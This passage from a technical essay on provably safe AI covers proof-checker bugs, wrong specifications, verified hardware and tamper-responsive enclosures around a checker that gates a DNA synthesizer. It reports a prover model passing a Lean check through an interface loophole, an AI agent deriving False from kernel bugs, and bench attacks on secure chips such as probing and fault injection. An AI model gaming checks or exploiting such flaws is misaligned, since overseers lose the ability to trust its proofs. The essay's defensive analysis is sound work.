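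This bug was more serious because it also defeated *Comparator*, Lean's recommended tool for judging proofs from untrusted sources (Lean, 2026). Comparator relies on one program to export the proof and another to restrict what the untrusted code can do, and it can also run nanoda as a second kernel. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Machine Logic's blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that other provers, including Isabelle, have had soundness bugs too.

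OpenAI later reported three more soundness problems that it found through adversarial AI testing. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* reports that an OpenAI agent turned one of them into two separate proofs of False. Lean's developers have fixed all of these bugs, and the public search for them makes Lean safer. But these cases also give good reason to doubt that a few people reading a complex kernel will find every bug a capable AI can find. They are weaker evidence against Metamath Zero, which has no nested data types, although far fewer people have tried to break it.

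Software around a kernel can also mislead people who rely on the kernel. A blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), shows Lean apparently approving a very short proof of a theorem that took Andrew Wiles years. The trick used a flaw in the function that cuts up strings of text, not in the kernel's rules. Trail of Bits contrasts the short proof with what it calls a vast one by Anthropic's model Claude.

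AI systems have used similar loopholes during ordinary work. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes an attempt by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B at a problem from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. The proof looked like a standard induction and compiled successfully. But at the difficult step, it tried several methods that failed, then fell back on `apply?`, a command meant only to suggest next steps. A bug in Lean's interface made this count as success. The researchers caught it by asking Lean to list the axioms the proof relied on. This did not require any wish to deceive, because training that rewards a model whenever the software reports success can reinforce loopholes as well as valid methods.

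*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that Lean 4.20.0 fixed the `apply?` bug, and describes two other ways to get an undeserved success. The Lean command `native_decide` lets a proof use the result of running compiled code, which adds the entire compiler to the trusted computing base. Compiler bugs have led to proofs of False this way. A solver can also "prove" a statement by citing an existing axiom that asserts it. A checker for the synthesizer should therefore reject any submission that uses an axiom outside a fixed list.

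Even a correct proof checker has to read its input, which can trigger bugs in the software it runs on. The blog post *who watches the watchers* reports that an automated testing tool found two bugs by feeding malformed files to lean-zip, a compression program with machine-checked proofs. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the code beneath every Lean program, including any proof checker written in Lean. When a program tried to read an enormous number of bytes, the runtime's calculation of how much memory to reserve wrapped around, much like $i + 1$ above, and it reserved only 23 bytes. The other bug was in lean-zip itself, which could fail because it accepted a size stated in the file without validating it.

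### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A perfect proof checker would eliminate all these failures, but the theorem might still not state what people meant. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project that used AI to formalise statistical learning theory in Lean, calls this its most dangerous failure. Three wrong statements survived several rounds of review by the AI, which kept reporting gaps in its proofs and restructuring them ever more drastically until people constructed counterexamples and saw that the statements were false. A statement that is too weak is harder to catch, because it is easier to prove than the right one and there would be no failed proof to alert anyone.

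*Algebraic World Model* (2026) measured how well formal checks catch such mistakes in models of games. The researchers planted errors and compared a simple Python checker with a procedure based on Lean. Both rejected all 12 invalid proofs, but only the Lean procedure caught the three mismatches between the Python and Lean versions of a model. A separate audit flagged all six theorems that were true only because their conditions could never arise or because they covered no starting positions. Lean's kernel accepted those theorems because they do follow from their premises. Neither method caught errors in the rules of the game, or theorems about the wrong goal or the wrong version of the model.

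The synthesizer's rule that $P(x)$ never matches an entry in $H$ could fail in the same way. If a loading fault leaves $H$ empty, every program satisfies the rule, including one that prints any sequence a customer asks for. If the list uses capital letters and the synthesizer accepts lower-case ones, a definition of $\mathrm{match}$ that treats the two as different may never find a match. In either case, the AI can supply a valid proof and the checker will sign.

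Some precautions take little effort. Carneiro suggests that a specification file include extra theorems to confirm that its definitions behave properly. For the synthesizer, people could require proofs that $H$ is not empty and that $\mathrm{match}(h, h)$ is true for every entry. They could also write a deliberately dangerous program and prove that it violates the specification. *AI4SLT* recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it. These checks would not reveal that experts had left a pathogen off the list.

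### Can anyone write the specification?

Critics of the 2023 proposal have focused on this point. One commenter on the forum LessWrong considered an AI that provably refuses to help terrorists spread harmful viruses. Nobody knows how to define "virus", "terrorist" or "help" as mathematical properties of an AI's inputs and outputs. Even "this picture shows a dog" has no usable formal definition. The best available definition is whatever a trained neural network computes, so a proof based on it would require people to trust the network. Another commenter pointed out that if an AI writes the specification, the problem becomes making that AI safe.

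Andrew Dickson, who wrote a critique of formal verification for AI safety, applied the objection to DNA. Proving that a new sequence is harmless would require a formal account of harm and of everything the sequence might do in a human body. He noted that a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, said that such a proof would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods. But he argues that a proof relative to a world model and a specification only moves the problem, since people still have to be convinced that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

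Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic test of whether DNA is safe for humans. He assumes that a biosafety board draws up a list of permitted sequences, and that the checker stops an AI from making anything else. He thinks coarse limits are enough to prevent the worst outcomes. The first specifications could be digital versions of existing rules, such as those for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. All software could also have to meet standard requirements, such as never reading outside its own memory or revealing private data. He agrees that choosing the rules is hard, and thinks it should be one of humanity's main activities for the next decade.

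The critics had some basis for their reading. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI design tools would not synthesize biochemical designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", and proving that would take much more than comparing a design with a list. But a commenter on Dickson's critique was right that Dalrymple and colleagues' example, a machine that cannot make certain pathogens, involves a far narrower question.

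The synthesizer shows what the narrower version achieves. If $A$ is the board's list of permitted sequences, the specification becomes

$$\forall x: \quad P(x) \in A \;\text{ or }\; P(x) = \text{refuse}.$$

This specification requires no definition of harm and no biology. Omissions are also less dangerous than with the hazard list, because a gap in the permitted list only blocks a harmless order, while a pathogen missing from the hazard list gets through. The critics' objections therefore apply to the board rather than to the specification. The board has to decide what is safe by ordinary scientific judgment, and an AI might try to mislead it.

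A permitted list makes the synthesizer much less useful for research. There are $4^{1000}$, or about $10^{602}$, possible sequences of 1,000 letters, and laboratories often want one that nobody has made before. The board would have to approve each new sequence, and under pressure it might start approving them with little scrutiny. A list would suit a factory that makes the same few products much better than a university laboratory.

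A program can meet Omohundro's standard software requirements, such as staying within its own memory and protecting private data, and still print the sequence of a pathogen. Engineers could formalise some existing laboratory rules, such as a rule that two doors must never be open together, but not others, such as a rule that staff must have suitable training.

A permitted list also makes proofs less necessary, because the checker could compare each sequence with the list before signing it, without a proof about the program that chose it. Proofs are more useful for properties that people can state exactly but that no single comparison can check, such as a guarantee that the control program never opens two incompatible valves at once, whatever series of orders it receives.

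## How far a proof can reach: program, circuit and physical device

A proof about the synthesizer's control program assumes that every machine instruction behaves as formally defined. Milawa's soundness proof also stops at a model of the processor. Other researchers have extended proofs down to the circuit, and for a few small devices they have linked a one-page specification to the signals on individual wires. These proofs remove the compiler and the processor's design from the trusted computing base. But every such proof ends at a description of the hardware, and someone still has to establish that the physical device matches it.

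### The levels beneath a program

A digital circuit rests on a stack of models, and software adds more levels above it. Each level can fail in ways that the level above does not show.

| Level | What it describes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Variables and functions, in a language such as C | The programmer makes a mistake |
| Machine code | The same program as a list of processor instructions | The compiler translates the program wrongly |
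| Instruction set | What each instruction does to memory and registers | The manual is wrong or leaves a case open |
| Register-transfer level | The circuit's registers and the logic between them | The design computes wrongly, as the Pentium did when dividing |
| Gates | A network of simple logic elements | The design software translates the logic wrongly |
| Layout | The shapes of silicon and metal on the chip | A connection is missing, or two wires are too close |
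| Transistors | Voltages, currents and delays | A signal arrives too late, as in Plundervolt |

A lower level implements a higher one if everything the lower level can do is something the higher level allows. Take a simple processor that needs $n$ clock cycles for an instruction. Let $\alpha$ be a function that takes the complete state of the circuit and picks out the part a programmer can see, leaving out half-finished work. The proof has to show that

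$$\alpha(\mathrm{circuit}^n(s)) = \mathrm{instruction}(\alpha(s))$$

for every state $s$ that the circuit can be in when an instruction starts. In words, running the circuit for $n$ cycles and then looking at the result gives the same answer as applying the manual's definition directly. If the circuit also starts in the right state, it follows the manual for programs of any length, because the equation applies again at each new instruction.

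Proofs of this kind can be joined. If a compiler provably turns source code into equivalent machine code, and a circuit provably executes machine code, then the source program runs correctly on the circuit. People then need to read only the specification at the top and the circuit model at the bottom. A mistake in the definition of an instruction does no harm if both proofs use the same definition, because the circuit then executes the instruction as the compiler expects.

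### Proofs from software down to the circuit

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia proved that its 8,700 lines of C implement an abstract specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 for each line of C, and the prover Isabelle checked it. The work took roughly 20 person-years, about 11 specific to seL4 and the rest spent on reusable tools. The team found 144 defects that earlier testing had missed.

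The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, some hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were all correct. A 2013 proof showed that the compiled machine code matched the C, so the compiler no longer had to be assumed correct. Another proof showed that the kernel stops programs from passing information to each other in ways the system's owner has not allowed, but it did not cover timing. A checker that runs a single program has little use for such a kernel, so seL4 is relevant here mainly because it shows how much expert labour it used to take to prove a few thousand lines of code correct.

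CakeML is a programming language with a verified compiler. In 2019, Andreas Lööw, Ramana Kumar and colleagues built a simple processor for it called Silver. They proved theorems that connect what a CakeML program should output to the behaviour of Silver's circuit, as described in Verilog, a common language for describing circuits at the register-transfer level. They ran their examples, including the CakeML compiler itself, on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The theorems assume that the FPGA worked and that the commercial software that turned the Verilog into an FPGA configuration made no mistakes. Candle, the proof checker with a soundness proof, is also written in CakeML, so it is a natural candidate to run on a processor of this kind.

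A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology verified the whole behaviour of smaller systems, including their communication with the outside world. In 2021, Andres Erbsen and colleagues verified a controller that switches a light bulb on and off in response to network commands. The proof covered the application, the driver for the network card, the compiler and a pipelined processor that runs RISC-V, an open instruction set. It showed that the signals leaving the processor follow a short description of correct behaviour whatever packets arrive, including malformed ones. The proof assumed that the network card follows its manual and that the software that turned the verified design into an FPGA configuration works correctly.

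The MIT group's 2024 system was a garage-door opener that acts only on messages authenticated with public-key cryptography. The proof went from the mathematics of elliptic curves to the machine code and included a limit on memory use, but it stopped at the instruction set and did not cover a processor. The opener does almost the same job as the synthesizer's firmware, which must also act only on properly authenticated messages. That firmware is probably the link in the checker's chain closest to something researchers have already built and proved.

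### Proving that a device leaks nothing extra

The theorems about Silver and the light bulb concern only outputs, so a checker could satisfy a theorem of this kind and still reveal its signing key through the time it takes to sign. Programmers usually address this by assuming the hardware can reveal only certain things, such as which memory addresses a program uses, and writing code that keeps secrets out of them. But that assumption may be wrong for a particular processor. For example, a widely used verified cryptography library assumes that multiplication takes the same time for all numbers, which is false on one common ARM processor.

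Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2022), in *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement*, avoided such lists. A hardware security module is a device with a single security-critical function, such as making signatures. Their framework, Knox, compares the module's behaviour at its wires with a short specification. They verified three simple modules, including a token that generates one-time passwords. The token had 2,950 lines of Verilog and 360 lines of C and assembly, while its specification took 10 lines beyond the definition of the password algorithm.

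The definition imagines two situations. In the real one, an honest user sends commands such as "sign this message" through a driver $d$, a program that turns commands into signals on the input wires. An attacker can bypass the driver, set every input wire and read every output wire on every clock cycle. In the ideal one, the honest user's commands go straight to the specification $M_s$, and the attacker's wires lead to an emulator $e$. The emulator must imitate the circuit cycle by cycle, but it can't see the secret key. It can only send commands to the specification and read the responses. The circuit $M_i$ is an information-preserving refinement of the specification if some emulator makes the two situations indistinguishable:

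$$M_i \approx_{\mathrm{IPR}[d]} M_s \iff \exists e \;\; \forall t: \; \mathrm{Real}_{d, M_i}(t) = \mathrm{Ideal}_{e, M_s}(t)$$

Here $t$ is any sequence of honest commands and attacker's signals. Each side of the last equation is everything the user and the attacker then observe.

Suppose an attacker watching the real circuit can see that signing takes three cycles longer when the first bit of the key is 1. The emulator would have to reproduce that delay without knowing the key, so no emulator works for both kinds of key and the proof fails. If an emulator does exist, the attacker could have computed everything he saw from the specification's responses alone, so the circuit leaked nothing more. The specification still needs careful reading, because if it included a command that returns the key, a device that revealed the key would pass.

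Knox relates the circuit to the specification directly, with no levels in between. For public-key signatures, the distance from the mathematics to the circuit was too great for an automated solver to bridge. In 2024, Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, in *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, introduced Parfait, which divides the distance into five levels: the specification, a language designed for proofs, C, assembly and the circuit. They proved that the property carries over from level to level:

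$$M_1 \approx_{\mathrm{IPR}[d_{12}]} M_2 \;\text{ and }\; M_2 \approx_{\mathrm{IPR}[d_{23}]} M_3 \;\Rightarrow\; M_1 \approx_{\mathrm{IPR}[d_{12} \circ d_{23}]} M_3$$

They verified four modules. One makes ECDSA signatures with 2,300 lines of code on a processor described in 13,500 lines of Verilog, and it leaks no more than a 40-line specification allows. Moving an application to a second processor took a developer only two more hours. The specification also covers $k$, the secret number that ECDSA needs for each signature. The module computes $k$ from a counter and a second secret key, and when the counter reaches its maximum, it refuses to sign rather than reuse a value.

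Parfait's guarantees do not cover an attacker who measures power use, temperature or radio emissions. The method works for simple processors, but Athalye and colleagues expect that fast ones, like those in servers, would need new ideas. Computers checked the individual proofs and the general theory, but not the argument that connects them, which is on paper.

A checker's specification could have the same form. For a secret key $K$ and version $v$ of the safety specification, it would be roughly

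$$\mathrm{step}(K, (P, \pi)) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{sign}_K(\mathrm{fingerprint}(P),\, v) & \text{if } \pi \text{ proves that } P \text{ meets } S_v \\ \text{reject} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Parfait requires a module's running time to depend only on the command, not on the module's secrets. This suits a proof checker, which spends nearly all its time processing the program $P$ and the proof $\pi$. The AI wrote both, so neither is secret from it, and only the signature involves the key. The main difficulty is the size of the proofs. Parfait's modules read each command into a fixed block of memory, but a proof might be gigabytes long. A checker would therefore have to read it in pieces, and the proof about the checker would have to cover every intermediate state.

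Parfait's signing module receives its key in a command, so at least one outside system has known the key. A checker should instead generate its own key from a physical source of random numbers. Zhao (2024), an MIT thesis, extends the definition to modules that contain such a source and presents a tool for proving that they meet it.

### Proofs that AI writes

If verifying a checker from top to bottom took 20 person-years, as seL4 did, few organisations would do it. AI has quickly started to change that. *Large Lemma Miners* (November 2025) noted that none of the earlier work it reviewed had used language models to prove hardware correct against a given formal specification. By the summer of 2026, several groups had done so.

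Much of the work in a hardware proof is finding an invariant, which for a circuit is a statement that holds on every clock cycle. For example, suppose a 4-bit counter starts at 0 and goes up by 2 each cycle, returning to 0 after 14, and someone wants to prove that it never shows 7. Assuming that it doesn't show 7 now isn't enough to prove that it won't show 7 next, because a counter at 5 would move to 7. The counter can never reach 5, but the assumption doesn't exclude that case. The proof works once someone adds the statement "the counter is even", which is true at the start, remains true after each step and rules out 7.

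A language model can suggest such statements, and an ordinary solver can test them, so a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot make a false claim pass. *CIll* (2026) used this method to help prove that three small RISC-V processors comply with their instruction set. One of them, PicoRV32, is also one of the two processors in Parfait's modules. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) reports that language models still normally make the proposals while conventional tools establish correctness.

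Models have also become much better at writing whole proofs. Kan (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, reports that a general coding agent proved every lemma in the study without expert help, including all 318 from a library where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. These proofs were about software, but hardware proofs in the same languages have followed.

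The most ambitious proof is in Lee and Kang's *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026). Fast processors carry out instructions out of program order when that saves time, and with several cores the effects can become visible. Suppose one core writes 1 to $x$ and then to $y$, both initially 0, while another core reads $y$ and then $x$. The second core can read 1 from $y$ and 0 from $x$ if it carries out its second read first. RISC-V permits this but forbids many other strange results. Lee and Kang proved that their design never produces a forbidden result, for any program and any number of cores.

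AI agents wrote most of the proof scripts. The researchers designed the circuit, wrote the first versions of the specifications, and checked about 500 lines of AI-written definitions by hand. An agent found a mistake in one of the researchers' specifications. Another mistake was in an agent's definition for one group of instructions, which ruled out an order of events that the circuit can produce, and the researchers had to suggest the correction. The proof does not cover timing or the caches, where Spectre and Meltdown attacks leave traces of secret data. A slow, simple processor would be better for a checker, but the result shows that size alone no longer prevents a circuit from being verified.

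*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a much smaller chip and a far longer chain of verification. In five weeks, AI agents directed by Hickey produced an application, a verified compiler and a RISC-V processor, which he submitted for manufacture. No human wrote any of the circuit description or reviewed any of the proofs. Lean's kernel checked the link from the specification to the parts of the design that the agents generated from that specification. The links below that rely on equivalence checks, in which a solver searches for an input on which two versions of a circuit would differ and finds none.

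Hickey is unusually exact about how far the proofs go. In the first design he submitted, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (cells that each store one bit), or 31.9%, came from definitions that Lean had checked. AI agents wrote the description of the other 614 directly. He later revised the design and gives no such figure for the new version. No chip exists yet, and the manufacturer estimates delivery in May 2027. Different AI agents also built the three tools that check the chain, and the tools' results conflicted twice before the agents reconciled them. That may be good enough for a demonstration, but Tegmark and Omohundro's rule against letting AI write the proof checker would exclude these tools here, since a hostile AI that wrote all three could make their results match.

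The gap is partly due to a missing tool. As of August 2026, Hickey had found no public, general program for translating Verilog into Lean, so Lean could not check the lower links. *Rtl2lean* (2026) describes a translator for register-transfer-level designs in which Lean's kernel must accept every AI-written lemma before the proof can use it. But the kernel checks only proofs about the translated design. If the translator translates the Verilog incorrectly, the result is a valid proof about a different circuit, so the translator is part of the trusted computing base until someone verifies it.

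### VIPER

Hickey's careful account of what each link rests on contrasts with an earlier project that ended in a lawsuit. In the 1980s, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of Britain's Ministry of Defence, designed a 32-bit microprocessor called VIPER for uses where a failure could kill people. The designers made it easier to verify by keeping it simple, for example by leaving out interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop one task and start another.

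The designers described VIPER at four levels. The top level defined what each instruction does, the next broke instructions into major steps, the third showed the main blocks of the circuit, and the lowest described the gates. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University used the prover HOL to show that the description in major steps implements the top level. She also completed part of a proof that the block diagram implements the major steps. The laboratory compared the blocks with the gates by other methods, mainly a very thorough form of simulation. No formal proof therefore connected the top level to the gates, yet promoters of the chip presented it as formally proved.

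Cohn objected to such claims in a 1989 paper. She pointed out that a proof connects one description with another, and that neither a physical chip nor its designers' intentions are descriptions. NASA, which was interested in verified processors, had the American company Computational Logic review the work. The reviewers were Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, who had verified a processor of his own a few years earlier. They concluded that nobody had formally verified VIPER in the sense of a complete proof.

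Charter Technologies, a British company that had licensed VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, claiming, among other things, that it had been misled about the proof. The company went out of business before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on what a seller may call "proved". Anyone who buys a checker could be misled about its proof, because "proved correct" means little unless the seller also states which highest-level and lowest-level descriptions the claim covers, and whether a proof, a solver or a simulation supports each link between them.

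### Whether a proof can cover the object itself

Dickson made Cohn's point about descriptions again in a 2024 critique of formal verification. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that models of physical objects yield estimates, not guarantees. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that certain bugs would not make the landing software fail. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, or what would happen if a transistor in the computer was defective. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so such proofs would not address the other 80%.

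Dickson adds that a physical model needs accurate measurements of the starting state, which are often harder to obtain than the model. Even with a perfect proof about a DNA synthesizer, its owner would not know whether the machine in the room was the one the proof describes. He concludes that guarantees about physical devices would always need thorough and continuing inspection.

Omohundro answers that physics is much better understood than this suggests. The accepted theory correctly predicts every experiment at energies below about $10^{11}$ electronvolts, outside extreme places such as the surroundings of a black hole. Breaking a chemical bond takes less than 10. An attacker would have great difficulty creating conditions in which the theory fails. He also argues that a proof does not have to predict exactly what a system will do, only to keep it within bounds. For a mass $m$ on a spring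 of stiffness $k$, without friction, the energy

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

stays constant, so the displacement $x$ can never exceed $\sqrt{2E/k}$. This holds for all time, and nobody has to calculate where the mass is at any moment. Finally, he points out that engineers can choose designs that are easy to prove things about, and avoid the rest.

Digital circuits support Omohundro's argument well because their designers already rely on bounds. Suppose each gate on a one-volt chip reads any input below 0.3 volts as a 0 and any input above 0.7 as a 1, and its output is always below 0.1 or above 0.9. Noise of up to 0.2 volts on the wire between two gates then doesn't change how the second gate reads the signal. The second gate restores a clean signal, so small errors do not add up, however long the circuit is. To prove that the gates behave as logic, an engineer needs limits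 on each gate's voltage and delay but not their exact values. Human bodies, Dickson's hardest example, have nothing comparable. Dickson's point about measuring the starting state also matters little here, since a reset signal puts every register into a known state.

Dickson is right about where the limits come from. Engineers measure samples, fit a model and add a margin, but real gates vary and age. If each of 100,000 gates has a one-in-a-billion chance of falling outside its limits, the chance that at least one does is up to one in 10,000. This is a good estimate, but not a theorem about any particular chip. Better physics would not remove all of the uncertainty, because accepted theory already covers the ordinary cosmic rays that occasionally flip a bit, and it gives only the probability that one will.

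For accidents, an estimate like this is enough, because designers can repeat a calculation or add spare circuits until the risk is negligible. An attacker is different because he can choose the conditions. Omohundro makes this distinction himself: probabilities are adequate for events that an adversary cannot influence, but models also have to include the ways in which he might break their assumptions. What anyone can hope to prove about a physical checker therefore has a condition attached:

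$$\text{the chip matches its design, and voltage, temperature and clock stay within limits} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the chip implements its gates}$$

Plundervolt violated a condition on the left-hand side of this statement by lowering the voltage, and no proof about the right-hand side could have stopped it. The statement is still useful because it lists the conditions designers have to monitor or enforce, but the list may be incomplete. Before 2014, hardly anyone would have included a limit on how often a program opens the same row of memory. Omohundro proposes deriving the full list from physics. This is possible in principle for a small chip, but nobody has done it for a real one.

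Current practice in the chip industry is well short of that. A commenter on Dickson's essay who knew the field explained that engineers use formal proofs for parts of a processor and random simulation for the whole. He cited a 2023 paper in which proving one division circuit correct took seven and a half hours of computing. Others replied that each proof only has to be done once, and that separate parts can be proved in parallel. They are probably right about the digital part of a checker, since Parfait's modules are whole devices rather than parts. Dickson's description is more accurate for now below the level of gates, where good engineering can make failure very unlikely and a proof can make clear what the engineering has to achieve.

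### Does the 2026 impossibility result apply?

In June 2026, another critic, Gumbau Mezquita, argued in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that even in theory, no algorithm can certify the safety of a general AI in a way that is infallible, complete and fast. "Complete" means that the algorithm approves every safe system. The argument starts from Rice's theorem of 1953. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

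The theorem is correct, and it would rule out a checker that takes any program and works out by itself whether the program is safe. The checker at the synthesizer only has to check a proof that someone else found, and it rejects the program if the proof is missing, wrong or too long. This sacrifices completeness for reliability and speed. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this tradeoff, and writes that with proof-carrying code the verifier "remains fast and tractable". As a result, an AI cannot carry out safe actions whose proofs exceed the permitted size.

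Gumbau Mezquita's results do allow people to verify the checker itself, because the safety of any one fixed, finite system is decidable. No algorithm can certify a property for all possible finite systems at once, but a checker's designers don't need that. The paper adds that even one finite system can be impractically slow to check in the worst case. This is a real obstacle when a system has to be checked as it is, but it matters much less when designers can discard any circuit they can't prove correct. The proof succeeded for Parfait's four modules.

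One of the paper's stronger claims does not apply to proof checkers: that every verifier with limited time can be fooled by a system that behaves well on the inputs the verifier examines and badly on others. The theorem behind this claim defines a verifier as something that observes a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, whereas a proof checker reads the program's text. The three conditions for the table-reading loop covered every value of $i$, including values that nobody will ever test, so they left no unexamined input for an attacker to use.

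The second half of the paper proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safe self-modifying system will still be safe after its next change. It concludes that only systems that have stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. The proof assumes that some permitted change turns a safe system into an unsafe one. If a system may adopt a new version only after a sound checker has accepted a proof that the version is safe, no permitted change does this, and the theorem doesn't apply. The system can then keep changing as long as it finds proofs.

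The result is still a useful warning that a proof about one version of the checker does not carry over to the next, so new firmware needs a new proof before anyone installs it. Gumbau Mezquita also describes the period when a modified system is already running but its verifier has not finished. The synthesizer avoids this period by waiting for a verdict before it runs.

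## The enclosure: detecting intrusion and erasing keys

A proof about the checker's circuit applies only while the chip matches its design and its voltage, temperature and clock stay within limits. Anyone with the device on a laboratory bench can violate these conditions. The enclosure therefore has to detect the attempt and erase the signing key before the attacker can read or use it. Without the key, the checker can't sign an acceptance, so the synthesizer stays idle.

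### Resistance, evidence and response

In *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, Smith and Weingart (1998) describe a security card they helped to develop at IBM. They use "tamper resistance" only for packaging that is hard to get through, like the wall of a safe, though people often call any physically protected device "tamper-resistant". They use "tamper evidence" for packaging that nobody can open without leaving lasting marks, like the seal on a jar. "Tamper response" means that the device senses an intrusion and acts on it, usually by erasing its secrets (zeroization).

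Evidence is of little use for a checker in a customer's laboratory, because somebody has to look at the seal and be willing to report what he sees. Smith and Weingart also worried that a device could look perfect after someone had opened and reassembled it, and that a manufacturer with the skill to inspect it might not want the liability for calling it clean. Resistance alone only delays an attacker. They combined it with sensing and response, so that getting in takes long enough for the device to react:

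$$t_{\text{sense}} + t_{\text{erase}} < t_{\text{reach}}$$

Tough packaging increases the time an attacker needs to reach the key. Good sensors and a fast erasing circuit reduce the time needed to detect the intrusion and erase the key. An attacker can try to get in faster, blind the sensors or slow the erasure, and a good enclosure has to prevent all three.

### What an attacker gains at the bench

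Once the chip is exposed, an attacker can place a fine probe on a wire and record the data that crosses it, and he may not need to probe many wires. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* explains that with common encryption methods such as DES and RSA, watching a single bit during the calculation can be enough to work out the key.

He can also observe a chip without touching its wiring. Manufacturers mount most fast chips face down, which leaves the bare back of the silicon facing up. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so he can thin the back and watch transistors switch through it. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026) describes how a researcher, Antonio Saavedra, could recover part of an FPGA's configuration this way. The configuration arrives encrypted, but Saavedra observed it at an internal port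 after the chip had decrypted it. AMD considers such an attack outside that chip's threat model and advises customers at high risk to consider a tamper-responsive enclosure.

A laser, a radio pulse or a brief voltage change can make a circuit compute wrongly. An attacker who has the device on a bench can choose where and when to cause a fault. Testing the accept word twice therefore gives less protection, because someone who can aim a fault at the first test can probably aim one at the second. A fault can also help the attacker without changing a verdict, since a single faulty RSA signature can reveal the private key.

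### How the defences accumulated

Early bank security modules, such as the IBM 3848, erased their keys when someone opened the lid. According to the University of Cambridge, the obvious attack was to drill through the lid, so makers added light sensors and tilt switches. Later they embedded the electronics in epoxy resin. Drilling into the resin left visible damage, but a person alone with the device for a few minutes could scrape it away with a knife and attach an instrument to the processor's wires.

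IBM addressed this in the 1980s with a system called µABYSS. Its designers wound nichrome wire, about 0.08 millimetres thick, around the electronics before embedding them in resin. Anyone who cut through the resin would also break the wire, which erased the keys. IBM developed the idea further in a prototype called Citadel and then in a product, the 4758, which went on sale in August 1997.

The 4758 was a card that plugged into a PC and cost about $4,000, according to the University of Cambridge. It had its own 486 processor, 4 megabytes of working memory and 8.5 kilobytes of battery-powered memory for secrets. Because the memory was inside the protected package, an attacker could not simply attach a device to the memory bus, the way researchers later did with server enclaves.

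### Through the 4758 from the outside in

An attacker would first meet a grounded metal shield, which reduces the radio signals that escape. The potting, a solid filling around the package, lies beneath the shield, and the mesh lies inside the potting. To make the mesh, IBM wrapped flexible sheets around the electronics. The sheets carry four overlapping zig-zag conductors, which are hard to find because they are non-metallic and closely resemble the potting. Anything that removes the potting is also likely to damage them.

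The spacing of the conductors determines how small a hole the mesh can detect. Suppose that each conductor has width $w$, that the gap between neighbours is $g$, and that the mesh has $n$ layers, each shifted evenly relative to the last. A straight round hole, drilled at right angles to the mesh, must cut right through at least one conductor if its diameter $d$ satisfies

$$d \ge w + \frac{w+g}{n}.$$

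With conductors and gaps of 0.1 millimetres, one layer is certain to detect holes of 0.3 millimetres, and four layers are certain to detect holes of 0.15 millimetres. Each further layer helps less, because a hole narrower than the conductor cannot cut completely through it. Such a hole can still remove part of the conductor and change its resistance, so the monitoring circuit in the 4758 checks for changes in conductivity as well as breaks and short circuits.

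Other sensors watch the conditions in which the electronics work. Smith and Weingart describe these responses:

| Condition | Why it is dangerous | What the 4758 does |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature too low | Memory keeps its contents without power | Erases the secrets |
| Temperature too high | The processor may compute wrongly | Stops the processor; above the storage limit, erases the secrets |
| Ionizing radiation | Memory keeps its contents and circuits may fail | Erases the secrets |
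| Supply voltage too low | The processor may compute wrongly | Stops the processor until the voltage recovers |
| Supply voltage too high | The processor may compute wrongly | Erases the secrets |
| Irregular clock signal | The processor may skip or garble instructions | Smooths the signal before it reaches the processor |

The less drastic responses are for conditions that also occur without an attack. For example, the supply voltage passes through the range where the processor is unreliable every time someone switches off the PC, so a card that erased its keys each time would be useless.

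The monitoring circuit runs whether or not the PC is on. When it senses an intrusion, it grounds the secret memory's power line and disconnects the memory's other lines, so that no current can leak in through them and preserve the data. Then it holds the processor in reset. Cutting the memory's power is simpler than overwriting it, which would take energy and a working processor, and an attacker might have deprived the card of both.

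Cutting the power does not always erase the memory. Below about −20 °C, the contents can survive for many minutes, long enough for an attacker to get through the outer layers. X-rays can have a similar effect. A value stored in the same place for years can also leave a lasting imprint, so these devices move their secrets around.

The 4758 does not erase the programs in its permanent memory. That would also be acceptable for a checker, because an intruder could alter the proof checker and the specification, but the altered device would have no key to sign with.

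### What the 4758's certificate covered

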